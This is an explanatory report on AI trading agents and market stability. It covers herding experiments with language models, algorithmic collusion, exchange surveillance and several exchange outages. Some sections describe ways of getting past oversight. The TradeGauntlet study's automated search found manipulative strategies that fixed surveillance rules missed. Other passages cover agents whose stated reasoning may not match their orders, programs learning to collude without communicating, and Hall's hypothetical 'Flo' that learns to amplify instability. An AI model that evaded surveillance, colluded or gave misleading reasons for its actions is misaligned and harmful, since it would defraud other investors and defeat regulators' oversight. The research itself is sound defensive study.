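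In the experiment, traders take turns buying or selling an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did. The price rises after purchases and falls after sales. Hansen and Lee counted a decision as rational if the trader bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one. In the two main versions of the game, the LLMs did this 61% and 97% of the time, compared with 46% and 51% for human professionals. The LLMs traded the same way regardless of their signal in 9% and 0% of decisions, compared with 19% and 12% for the humans.

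The LLMs avoided following the crowd partly by mistake, because many of them overlooked what earlier purchases implied. For example, two traders might buy and raise the price from 50 to 84. If both were following good signals, a third good signal makes the asset worth about 93, so a trader who receives one should buy. Many of the LLMs instead reasoned that a good signal means a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100, valued it at 70, and sold.

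Hansen and Lee also got the models to herd in a version of the experiment where copying others is sometimes the profitable choice. After being told when copying was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions. A bank that tuned an agent for profit might cause herding in a similar way. The models were also sensitive to labels. When red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, although the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well.

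The two studies measured different kinds of herding, so they disagree less than they appear to. Hansen and Lee asked whether agents copy one another when each has its own information. In Wang and Saxena's market, all the agents read the same headline, so they can act alike without copying. Agents that rely on their own information over the crowd's help steady the market when that information is independent, but the same habit makes them all sell when they have the same false report.

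It also matters whether agents know what the asset is worth. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran markets in which the traders were all copies of one LLM and could calculate that the asset was worth 14. The price stayed close to 14 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o but drifted well above it with GPT-3.5. Human traders produced far larger bubbles. These are old models, but the result makes sense because false news can do little if every trader can work out the right price, which is possible for few real stocks.

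### Learning from rewards, and agreeing for the wrong reasons

The type of AI can matter as much as the information. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, describes a game in which investors decide whether to take their money out of a fund. If too many leave, the fund may fail, and those who stayed then get nothing.

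Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running score for each action. These investors all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive. Whenever a fund failed during training, the score for staying dropped, while withdrawing always paid a small, guaranteed amount. Once withdrawing had the higher score, the algorithm was unlikely to try staying again and learn that it usually paid more.

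LLM investors never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund's condition was middling, some copies of the same model withdrew and others stayed, because either choice made sense depending on what the other investors did. Giving each LLM slightly different private information made their decisions converge, but it had no effect on the Q-learning investors. A regulator who tested only one type of AI could therefore misjudge the other.

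In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether different LLMs make the same mistakes. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that could be explained by a gap between the stock's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more similar among the more capable models. Having the same maker made no significant difference to how similar they were.

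If N traders each have errors of variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter) and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ².

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. Ross and colleagues estimated that the variance was 0.021 with a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were added. Using many models therefore removes only about half of the variance.

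The evidence for a link with capability is weaker. The 21 pairs in the analysis come from only seven models, so they aren't independent. Less capable models may also have looked less alike because their answers were more random. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the smallest of three models produced the most efficient and most human-like market in its simulated auctions.

Ross and colleagues then put LLMs into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. When the LLMs had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the stock's true value. The result reversed when every LLM read the same eight comments saying that the stock's estimated value was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments, the average pricing error in an all-LLM market was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6,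 the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the effect probably came from following that instruction rather than from shared reasoning.

Following instructions can make agents act alike. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found that LLM agents in a simulated market with a realistic order book stuck to the strategies in their instructions even when they lost money. Wang and Saxena found something similar when they gave Luna different personalities. With a single neutral instruction, Luna's agents had ignored falling prices. When a fifth of the agents were told to trade like momentum investors, who buy what is rising and sell what is falling, the ten-minute selling program led to a crash in every run with 400 agents. A broker that offers customers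 a menu of ready-made strategies could therefore cause many agents to trade alike, even if the underlying model is cautious.

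## Surveillance and the rules against manipulation

Order checks, kill switches and price bands respond to amounts, faults and prices, so they might not stop a program that places orders of a reasonable size at reasonable prices and cancels them to mislead other traders. Surveillance is meant to catch this kind of manipulation.

### From order records to alerts

An exchange records every new order, change, cancellation and trade, with the time and the firm responsible. Surveillance software uses these records to rebuild the order book as it stood at each moment, which helps in judging whether a cancelled order could have misled other traders. A cancelled order for 5,000 shares could mislead them if only 500 other shares were waiting, but would be unlikely to if there were 500,000.

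The software then checks each account's activity for known forms of misconduct. A spoofing test flags accounts that trade on one side of the order book and cancel large orders on the other. Another test flags self-matches, in which an account buys from itself. Traders who do this on purpose can make a stock look more actively traded than it is, which is illegal.

Each match produces an alert. An analyst checks the account's history and any news that might explain the orders, then closes the alert or asks the firm about it. Most alerts don't prove manipulation by themselves, because honest traders often cancel orders too. A market maker, for example, continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and has to replace its offers whenever the price moves.

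### Following a trader across markets

If someone posts misleading orders on one exchange and profits on another, neither exchange can see the whole scheme in its own records. The first has a record of some cancelled orders, and the second of an ordinary trade.

The US built the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to combine such records. Brokers and exchanges report every order in US-listed stocks and options to this database, from the customer's first instruction to the final trade or cancellation. The SEC ordered its creation in 2012, after the Flash Crash showed how long investigators needed to assemble the records by hand. Brokers began reporting in 2020. Each customer has one code across all brokers, so someone who runs the same agent at Robinhood and at Public appears as one customer. But the trail doesn't record which AI model chose an order, so investigators can't use it to tell whether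 a thousand customers are using the same model. Reports also aren't due until the next morning.

In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers to the trail, a requirement that had raised privacy concerns. Investigators can still ask a broker who a customer is, but that takes longer. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for dividing the trail's costs between exchanges and brokers. The trail was still running at the start of 2026, while the SEC reviewed its scope and cost.

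The trail also leaves out futures, which a different agency, the CFTC, oversees. This is a serious gap because futures and shares move together, as they did in 2010, and a trader can push the price of one to profit from the other. Even with both sets of records, the evidence is ambiguous, because a firm that buys shares and sells futures within the same second may be manipulating the price but is far more likely to be hedging.

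### Two Claude models under surveillance

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI agents with honest tasks trade under surveillance. They ran 1,680 sessions on a simulated exchange, 1,440 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with its Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. Some sessions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct, and some included pre-trade checks.

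Neither model triggered an alert while buying. As market makers they triggered 15, all for self-matches, in which a model's new order traded against one it already had in the order book.

| Model and instructions | Sessions with alerts, no checks | Sessions with alerts, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 240 |
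| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 240 |

These look like careless mistakes, though Nandi and colleagues didn't try to measure intent. A broker would still have to investigate them, because a careless self-match and a deliberate one leave the same record.

The zeros in the last column don't mean that the models behaved better. The checks reject any order that would trade against the account's own, so a self-match can't happen. Nandi and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with limits on quantity. Suppose a check stops an account from displaying more than m times the normal quantity, and a detector gives an alert only at k times that quantity. If

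m < k,

the detector can never give an alert, whatever the agent tries to do. In the same way, a car that can't exceed 60 miles an hour will never set off a speed camera set at 70, however reckless the driver. A broker that wants to know how its agents behave should therefore study the orders its checks rejected as well as its alerts.

The checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, the amount it both bought and sold, by about 15%. Most of this drop probably had nothing to do with self-matches. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on how many different prices the model could quote at once, and only 16 were attempted self-matches. A check for self-matches alone would have removed every alert in the study, probably with a much smaller drop in fills, but Nandi and colleagues didn't test one.

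The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without a detectable loss of trades. Haiku had rarely matched its own orders even before the reminder, and with it lost about a fifth of its two-sided fills for no detectable benefit. A broker that gives every model it offers the same instructions could easily make some of them worse.

### What the fixed rules missed

Nobody had asked the models to cheat, so Nandi and colleagues used an automated search to test the surveillance rules against deliberate cheating. The search tried trading strategies and kept those that benefited from moving the price without triggering an alert. The researchers ran 24 searches under different controls and market conditions, with only 80 attempts in each, and tested the winning strategy from each search in 100 new sessions. The fixed rules flagged none of the 2,400 sessions.

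This is a bad result for the rules, but it doesn't show that manipulation is profitable. The strategies lost money overall, and moving the price only reduced the losses. They also held up poorly when Nandi and colleagues replaced the simulated prices with real ones from Nasdaq. Strategies found without any pre-trade checks then triggered alerts in more than half of the test periods. A new search on the real prices reduced that to about one in ten but lost some of the benefit.

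Nandi and colleagues trained a detector on examples of manipulative and honest sessions, and it caught all 2,400 sessions that the fixed rules had missed. However, its manipulative examples came from the same family of strategies that the search was choosing from, so a manipulator who used a different method might escape it. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker, though none of 400 sessions by four other honest programs.

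Adding more detectors didn't help on this test. A simple ratio of orders to trades caught 76% of the manipulative sessions and flagged 22 of the market maker's 100 sessions. Using all three detectors together caught no manipulative sessions that the learned detector had missed, and raised the market maker's false alerts to 23.

Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to do the same task as the search program. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. The refusals are a good sign, but they tested only one prompt, and the search that got past the rules didn't use a language model. The request was also easy to recognise because the prompt listed the surveillance rules and asked for a strategy to get past them, whereas a customer might only ask an agent to make as much money as possible.

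### Why most alerts would be false

A detector that catches every manipulator can still be wrong nearly every time it gives an alert, because manipulation is rare. Suppose an exchange examines 100,000 trading sessions, of which 100 are manipulative. The detector catches all 100, but it also flags 15% of the 99,900 honest sessions, which is 14,985. The share of alerts that are true is

100 ÷ (100 + 14,985) = 0.66%.

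An analyst would have to review about 150 alerts to find one manipulator. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing the full set would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

The 15% figure is too pessimistic for a whole market because it comes from the one honest program that the detector handled badly. Across all 500 honest sessions in the test, the rate was 3%.

| Honest sessions flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
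|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14,985 | 0.7% |
| 3% | 2,997 | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

For even half of the alerts to be true, the detector could flag only one honest session in a thousand. Showing this would take a much larger test. As a rule of thumb, a detector that gives no false alerts in n honest sessions could still have a false-alert rate as high as 3 ÷ n, so the exchange would need about 3,000 honest sessions without a false alert.

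The exchange could make the detector less sensitive to market makers, but this would reward manipulators for looking like market makers. Looking for accounts with repeated alerts seems better. If the test results held up, an honest market maker would trigger an alert in about three of 20 sessions, and a manipulator in all 20. This approach only works if the exchange can tell that the 20 sessions belong to the same customer, which is a good argument for CAT's customer codes.

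Even though only 0.66% of the alerts are true, they have some value, since the detector has cut the number of sessions to review from 100,000 to about 15,000 without missing any manipulators. But people stop paying attention to alerts that are nearly always false. At Citigroup in 2022, the staff on duty failed to act on 284 true alerts.

### Intent without a person

After an analyst finds a suspicious trading session, investigators may have to prove what the trader intended. US futures law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before it is executed. US rules against stock manipulation also depend largely on the trader's purpose. Prosecutors prove intent with chat messages, testimony from colleagues, or a trading pattern too regular to have a plausible innocent explanation.

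An AI agent doesn't fit this well. Its owner may have asked only for profit, and the company that built the model may never have thought about spoofing. A reinforcement-learning trader computes its orders from numbers and doesn't record reasons, so investigators won't find anything like a confession. An LLM agent does write out its reasoning, and investigators should read it, but that reasoning may not be what produced the order. The agent could place a misleading order while giving a respectable explanation for it.

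One way around the problem is to judge orders by their effect. British and European market abuse rules cover orders that give a false or misleading signal, even if nobody intended it, but allow a defence for legitimate trading. This suits AI agents better, but an order's effect doesn't always show whether it was honest. In one version of the TradeGauntlet market, with price reactions modelled on Microsoft's shares, a patient and honest market maker benefited more from the market's reaction to its orders than any manipulative strategy did.

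Another way is to hold a person responsible for whatever the software does. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) that British regulators already do this by holding trading managers to the conduct rules, so the managers have to make sure their algorithms comply. A manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is also responsible for any trouble the added complexity causes. This is sensible for banks and trading firms, but less convincing for a retail customer who typed a sentence into a phone and cannot test what the agent learned.

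Laws on collusion have a similar weakness, because they mostly prohibit agreements. Two petrol stations break the law if they agree to raise their prices, but not if each watches the other's sign and decides not to undercut it. Goldstein (2026) notes that detecting human collusion relies on explicit communication or shared intent, and that AI may reach the same outcome by other means.

### How traders can collude without communicating

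In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) test this possibility in a simulated market. A few traders have more information about an asset's value than everyone else, and each is a reinforcement-learning program trained to maximise its own profit. The programs never exchange messages and nobody tells them to cooperate, but they trade against each other repeatedly and their orders move the price.

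An invented example shows what they have to gain. Two traders know that a $10 share will soon be worth $12. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price for every share. If they buy 50 shares each, the price rises to $11 and each makes $50. The table gives one trader's profit for each combination of orders.

| | The rival buys 50 | The rival buys 70 |
|---|---|---|
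| **Buy 50** | $50 | $40 |
| **Buy 70** | $56 | $42 |

Buying 70 is more profitable whatever the rival does. So if they trade only once, both should buy 70, and each makes $42. Both would make more if they each bought 50, but neither can trust the other to do so.

Repetition changes this because each trader can see the last price. If both buy 50, the price is $11.00, and if one of them cheats, it is $11.20. Suppose each trader follows a simple rule: buy 50, but if the last price was above $11.00, buy 70 for one round. Cheating then gains a trader $6 now and costs $8 in the next round, so it is worthwhile only for a trader who values a dollar in the next round at less than 75 cents. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. A learning program that can take the last price into account can arrive at one by trial and error, because large orders tend to be followed by less profitable rounds.

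This works only if each trader can tell what the other did. If other people's random trades move the price by 50 cents, a trader who sees a price of $11.20 can infer almost nothing about what the rival did. The updated paper, Dou (2025), finds price-trigger strategies when there is little random trading and when investors who don't respond to information make up a large part of the market.

Under other conditions the programs still make excess profits, but through a less sophisticated mechanism that Dou calls "over-pruning bias". Suppose random buying adds a dollar to the price in one round, so that each program loses $28 if both bought 70 but breaks even if both bought 50. That one loss gives the large order such a low score that the program never tries it again, much as the simulated investors fled a healthy fund. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps choosing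 a high-scoring order until ordinary results bring its score back down. Over time both programs settle on small orders.

According to Hall's summary of the results, the programs' profits came close to those of a full cartel in some markets. This hurt other investors because prices contained less information and the market was less liquid. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a later paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) reports that the simulated algorithms also found ways to manipulate prices for profit.

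### How seriously to take the result

The two mechanisms deserve different reactions. Price-trigger strategies are collusion in all but the legal sense, and better algorithms won't eliminate them, because a trader that tries a larger order gets punished for it. Over-pruning is closer to incompetence. If a firm's program tried the large order a few more times, the firm would discover that it had been missing profits, which trading firms are usually good at noticing.

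Colliard (2025) describes a related experiment with a similar result, in which market makers use Q-learning to set clients' prices for an asset whose eventual value is either high or low. The slides call the mechanism "learning to compete" and contrast it with learning to collude. In a discussion of the work, Yang (2025) nonetheless calls the market makers' profits collusion, because competition should have driven them to zero. If market makers charge too much only because they haven't learned to undercut each other, collusion seems like the wrong word, though their customers still overpay.

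This collusion may not happen outside a simulation. The simulated programs learn by playing against one another in a market whose rules stay the same. Real traders face changing conditions and many kinds of rivals, and a new competitor can arrive at any time and buy the shares that the others have left. Goldstein used simulation partly because data on real AI traders are so limited, and for the same reason nobody can yet say how common this sort of collusion is.

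Ordinary surveillance would be unlikely to find it. In the example, each trader places one modest order per round, cancels nothing and contacts nobody. A supervisor with access to the programs could learn more by running them in a simulated market and forcing one to place a single large order. If the others traded more aggressively for a while and then went back to small orders, that would be good evidence of a price-trigger strategy. If they didn't react, the excess profits would more likely come from poor learning. Order records from a real market would be weaker evidence, because many other things change at the same time.

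### Learning to profit from instability

In a 2024 speech, Hall described a hypothetical trading program, "Flo", that could pose a more alarming problem than collusion. Flo makes money by predicting what other traders will buy and sell. Because it profits from sudden shifts in supply and demand, it may learn to make them larger or more frequent. In the extreme case, it would learn that unstable markets offer the biggest profits and would make any outside shock worse. This might not show up on a normal day, so a firm that tested the program only in calm markets could miss it.

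Hall called this a thought experiment and said it didn't describe anything happening in the market at the time. The argument depends on how much one program can move prices. A small trader can't create a panic, so it has no reason to learn to try, but a very large one might, and so might many small ones with the same training. The program would also need exposure to real or simulated crises to learn that they are profitable.

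Hall suggested training such programs on the rule books of regulators and exchanges, then testing whether they value compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught". TradeGauntlet's automated search shows why this distinction matters. The search lost points for every alert but not for misleading the market, and it found strategies that misled the market without triggering alerts. A firm that trains a trading program with penalties for surveillance alerts could get the same result by accident.

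Hall also proposed stress tests that would check for hidden incentives to amplify a shock, as well as whether a firm could survive one. Hall wanted firms to repeat the tests because a program that keeps learning can forget the rules or learn new behavior from the programs it trades with.

The Bank has since expressed more concern publicly. In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough, but by June 2026 Breeden said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as Seers reports in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. On November 11, 2026, Hall gave a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance, listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches*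 page as "Principals and Agents". He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's (2026) summary in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

Breeden also said that having a human approve every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. This makes Hall's earlier answer, that the manager is responsible, harder to rely on. A regulator can fine a manager for orders that nobody reviewed, but the threat of a fine prevents misconduct only if the manager can find out what the program has learned to do.

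## The software that exchanges and clearing houses run on

Market safeguards are computer programs too, and they fail when the computers they run on break down or when another program sends them a wrong number. In 2022, a Citigroup trader saw a false total because one bank's price feed was down. A fault at an exchange can affect every broker that trades there.

### How one wrong price spreads

Four systems at the centre of the stock market depend on one another:

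| System | What it needs | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Matching engine | Orders, price bands, notices of halts | Quotes and trades |
| Shared price feed | Quotes and trades from every exchange | Best prices, price bands, notices of halts |
| Halt logic | Quotes and price bands | The instruction to pause a stock |
| Clearing house's margin system | Trades and prices | Demands for collateral |

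Suppose a share is worth $50, but a fault empties most of the order book just before the market opens, and the first trade is at $40. The matching engine reports the trade, and the price feed uses it as the reference price for a 10% band, from $36 to $44. Every program follows its rules, yet the band stops buyers who would pay $48 from bidding above $44, and the halt logic soon pauses the stock.

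The clearing house may use the same prices. If a member has agreed to buy 100,000 of these shares at $50 and hasn't yet received them, the member appears to have lost

100,000 × ($50 − $40) = $1 million.

The margin system requires that much more collateral, plus a larger cushion because the price now looks volatile. To raise the cash, the member may have to sell other shares, which pushes down the prices of stocks that were correctly priced. Clearing houses normally screen out prices this odd, but a false fall of 3% would be much harder to spot than one of 20%.

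### The auctions that never ran

On January 24, 2023, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began trading without opening auctions in 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The SEC's findings in *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) begin with maintenance the evening before. The exchange settled the resulting case without admitting or denying the findings.

Staff had turned on the backup trading system, in a separate data centre, to work on its hardware. They meant to turn it off afterwards but sent the shutdown commands to the primary system, which was already off. At about 11 p.m. an automatic health check on the backup failed because the hardware work was unfinished and the backup was still running. Staff knew only about the unfinished work and marked the failure as resolved without looking further.

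The primary system started up soon after midnight, and at 1:01 a.m. both systems tried to connect to the shared price feed. The backup connected first for the 2,824 securities and sent leftover quotes with a price and quantity of zero, which the feed published. Another NYSE program, which reads the feed, then recorded that each of these securities had already been quoted that day. Normally the exchange sends no quotes until after the opening auction, so the primary system treated a quote as evidence that the auction was over.

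When the numbering of the data messages stopped making sense, staff found out that both the primary and backup systems were running. At 1:48 a.m. they shut down the backup and restarted the primary, which erased the false records from the primary's memory. But the program that read the feed still had those records, and by 2:20 it had sent them back. By about 3:33 staff believed they had fixed everything.

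At 9:30 the primary system skipped the auctions. It cancelled orders that customers had placed only for the auction, so the first trades came from the orders left in the order book. In 84 securities those trades were far from the going price, and the price bands based on them triggered pauses almost immediately. One company's share price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all systems were working. Staff discovered the missing auctions at 10:09, while investigating the pauses, and at 10:53 they still didn't know how many securities had missed their auction.

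The exchange eventually cancelled over 4,000 trades, paid its members more than $5.77 million for their losses and agreed to a $9 million penalty.

In a statement that Markets Media published at the time, NYSE blamed a "manual error" in its disaster-recovery setup. That explains why the backup was running, but not why a quote of zero could cancel an auction. The design was also flawed, because the exchange relied on an outside feed to learn what its own systems had done. The repairs dealt with both problems. Staff now need a second person's approval to mark a failed health check as resolved, and the primary system keeps its own record of which auctions have taken place. New monitoring also confirms that the auctions have run.

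The price bands made things worse that morning, much as they had in August 2015, because they held each of the 84 securities near a bad price.

### Berkshire Hathaway at $185.10

BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that about a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares went through at $185.10 at around 9:50 a.m. on June 3, 2024. The shares had closed at $627,400 the Friday before. A correct 10% price band would have prevented any trade below about $565,000.

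The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which the exchanges run jointly, calculates the bands for NYSE-listed stocks and publishes them on its price feed. CTA said in a notice quoted by The Stack that it had a problem with the bands between 9:30 and 10:27 and that a new software release may have caused it. CTA switched to its second data centre, which was still running the old version, and then restored the old version at the main site.

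CTA listed 40 stocks that the fault may have affected, according to the Lewiston Tribune (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that NYSE cancelled the Berkshire trades priced at or below $603,718.30, which was 3.8% below Friday's close.

Faulty bands can't be the whole explanation. Markets Media reproduced a post by the trader Joe Saluzzi, who doubted that the sales could have reached such a price without first filling the better bids in the order book. This is a good objection because a price band can only block trades. A faulty band explains why a sale at $185.10 was allowed, but not why an order was filled at that price. An order to sell at any price might use up the few bids for such an expensive share, but it should also have produced trades at the prices in between.

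CTA could recover this way only because its two sites were running different software. If it had installed the new release at both, switching sites would probably not have helped.

### Ten hours without futures

The Chicago exchange company CME emailed clients at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on November 27, 2025, Thanksgiving night, that it had halted its futures and options markets, according to Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025). The outage lasted more than ten hours. TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure* reported that it affected contracts on stock indexes, currencies, energy and metals.

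Overheating in a data centre caused the CME outage, not a fault in the trading software. CME's computers are in a data centre near Chicago owned by CyrusOne. CyrusOne said staff and contractors there had failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose.

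CME had some warning. CyrusOne first told clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time that day, more than 16 hours before CME's email, according to a confidential report on the causes cited in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME expected a short outage and didn't switch to its backup site near New York. CyrusOne has since added backup cooling, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). That makes a repeat in the same building less likely, but it doesn't help CME decide when to stop waiting for a repair and switch sites.

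Traders couldn't plan for this shutdown as they can for an ordinary trading halt, which has a set length and usually ends with an auction. A firm that had sold futures to hedge shares in Tokyo couldn't adjust the hedge at CME and didn't know when it would be able to. The failure still looks safer than the other two in one respect, because nobody could trade at a wrong price while the market was shut.

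### Two quieter failures in 2026

On October 15, 2026, a network fault at Nasdaq's data centre in Carteret, New Jersey, caused gaps in the price data from all its US stock markets, according to KSL's *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted*. The fault began at about 11:27 a.m., and Nasdaq declared it over at 2:25 p.m., according to 鲍's *纳斯达克：新泽西设施网络故障致数据馈送中断，当日已恢复正常*. It affected three exchanges, disrupting both the main feeds and the backups that came from the same facility. Nasdaq told customers to use its Chicago feed instead.

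Nasdaq said that trading was unaffected, which suggests that the matching engine kept working. But a broker that relied only on the Carteret feeds could have been missing some of the prices its order checks need.

Surveillance software can also fail, and other traders are less likely to notice. In September, Clancy (2026) reported in *Month-long power glitch hits key Apac trade surveillance tool* on a month-long disruption to a Nasdaq product used to detect misconduct in Asia-Pacific markets. Nasdaq restored the alerts, but users said that the tools for testing and calibrating them were still disrupted. A firm in that position still gets alerts but has trouble checking whether they are set correctly.

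### What the rules require

In the US, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) has applied to stock exchanges, their clearing houses and the shared price feeds since November 2015. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers most of the financial industry.

| | Regulation SCI | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Plan for future demand and run regular stress tests | Have enough capacity for peak volumes, including in stressed markets |
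| Testing | Test software changes and review the systems every year | Test important systems every year; selected firms also undergo simulated attacks |
| Backup | Keep a distant backup site; plan to restore critical systems within two hours and trading by the next business day | Keep and test backups; clearing houses must plan to recover within two hours |
| Reporting | Tell the SEC of a significant failure immediately, and in writing within 24 hours | Report a major incident within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |

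The American rule is narrower. It doesn't cover CME's futures markets, which have separate rules, or ordinary brokers such as Knight Capital. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

DORA also lets European supervisors oversee technology companies that many financial firms depend on, and in November 2025 they named 19 such companies, including cloud providers. An American exchange remains responsible for systems that a contractor runs for it, but the SEC has no comparable direct oversight of the contractor. The European Commission proposed revising its rules in November 2025 so that companies would report incidents under DORA and several other laws through a single portal.

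Compliance with either rule shows that a firm has procedures, but those procedures may not cover every way its systems can fail. NYSE had been subject to Regulation SCI for more than seven years when it missed the auctions, and it had written policies for much else. It monitored whether each security was open for trading but had no procedure for checking whether an auction had opened it, probably because nobody had imagined that a security could open without one. An annual review that compares a firm's systems with its list of procedures won't find a missing procedure unless the reviewer thinks of it first.

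The reporting deadlines have a similar weakness, because they start only when a firm realises that something is wrong. NYSE called the SEC at 10:19, only ten minutes after it discovered the missing auctions but 49 minutes after the market opened. Firms also don't always meet the written requirements. The SEC found that two of NYSE's exchanges lacked adequate backup and recovery plans for about a year after Regulation SCI took effect.

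### When many firms share a supplier

CME's outage came from one supplier to one exchange. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Financial Policy Committee was more worried about suppliers that many firms share. It judged that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly, partly because AI agents were becoming more capable. It added that recent incidents had shown how hard agents are to control, individually and when they interact. The committee also said that common technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together.

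A shared software supplier can make every firm more reliable and still make the system less safe. Suppose ten firms each run their own software, and each is out of action on one day in 100, independently of the others. Three or more would be out together on about one day in 8,800. If all ten move to a supplier that fails on only one day in 1,000, each firm has a tenth as many outages, but they all stop at once when the supplier fails. Outages of three or more firms therefore become almost nine times as frequent.

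These numbers are invented, but the dependence on suppliers is real. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. That figure doesn't measure how many firms use the same supplier, which matters most here.

According to UK Finance, the Bank's July report also covered the possibility that someone might shut down a shared service as a precaution and so disrupt many firms at once. Danielsson raised the same difficulty about kill switches.

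The committee still sees only limited use of AI agents in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In the October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures don't show how many of these agents could affect an exchange.

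None of the published explanations of the NYSE, CTA and CME failures involves AI agents, but an agent could make some of the same mistakes. An agent told to have the trading system ready by midnight might dismiss a failed health check because it already had a plausible explanation, as NYSE's staff did. NYSE's second approval would protect against that if the second approver were a person who investigated the cause, but a second copy of the same model might well accept the same explanation.

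AI may also make accidents more frequent. AI systems are getting better at finding flaws in software, so firms have to repair their software more often. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations face greater operational risks if they can't keep up with the faster pace of repairs. But each repair also carries risk, because it is a new software release, like the one that CTA suspected in 2024.

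Exchanges will have less time to install software. NYSE's maintenance period in 2023 ran from 5 p.m. to 11:30 p.m. *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday* (Graham, 2026) reports that NYSE, Nasdaq, Cboe, 24X and MEMX all planned to adopt a 23-hour trading day. That schedule leaves a trading system idle for one hour on a weeknight. Its operators must finish within the hour, wait for the weekend or work on one system while another is live, and NYSE's trouble began with two systems on at once.

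### Accidents and attacks

All the failures described so far appear to have been accidents, as do most in the public record. One exception is an intrusion at Intercontinental Exchange, NYSE's parent company. In April 2021 an outsider told the company that an intruder might have used a previously unknown flaw to get into its systems. Three years later, the SEC (2024) announced that the company had agreed to pay a $10 million penalty because nine of its subsidiaries, including NYSE, had not reported the intrusion to the agency in time. The penalty was not for any disruption to trading.

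The record probably understates attacks, because intruders usually try to stay hidden, whereas everyone notices when a market stops. Britain's cybersecurity agency counted over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024, according to a speech by Oakes on the Bank of England's website. Those figures cover the whole country, so they don't measure how often exchanges are attacked.

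Defences against accidents only partly protect against attacks. CTA recovered by going back to old software, but old software may contain the flaw that an intruder is using. NYSE's repairs should stop a stray quote from cancelling an auction again, but they wouldn't stop an intruder who controlled a price feed from reporting a price 2% too low mid-morning. The false price would be well within a 5% band, and the clearing house could demand collateral based on it before anyone noticed.

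## Crypto markets, where public code is the safeguard

A crypto exchange usually gives customers no time to object to a demand for collateral, while a clearing house gives its members at least a little. If the collateral runs short, a program called a liquidation engine closes the customer's position within seconds. Elsewhere in crypto, a smart contract replaces the bank or broker. This is a program on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, and it can hold millions of dollars. Anyone can read and use the contract, and often nobody can stop it.

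### One liquidation, and the ones that follow

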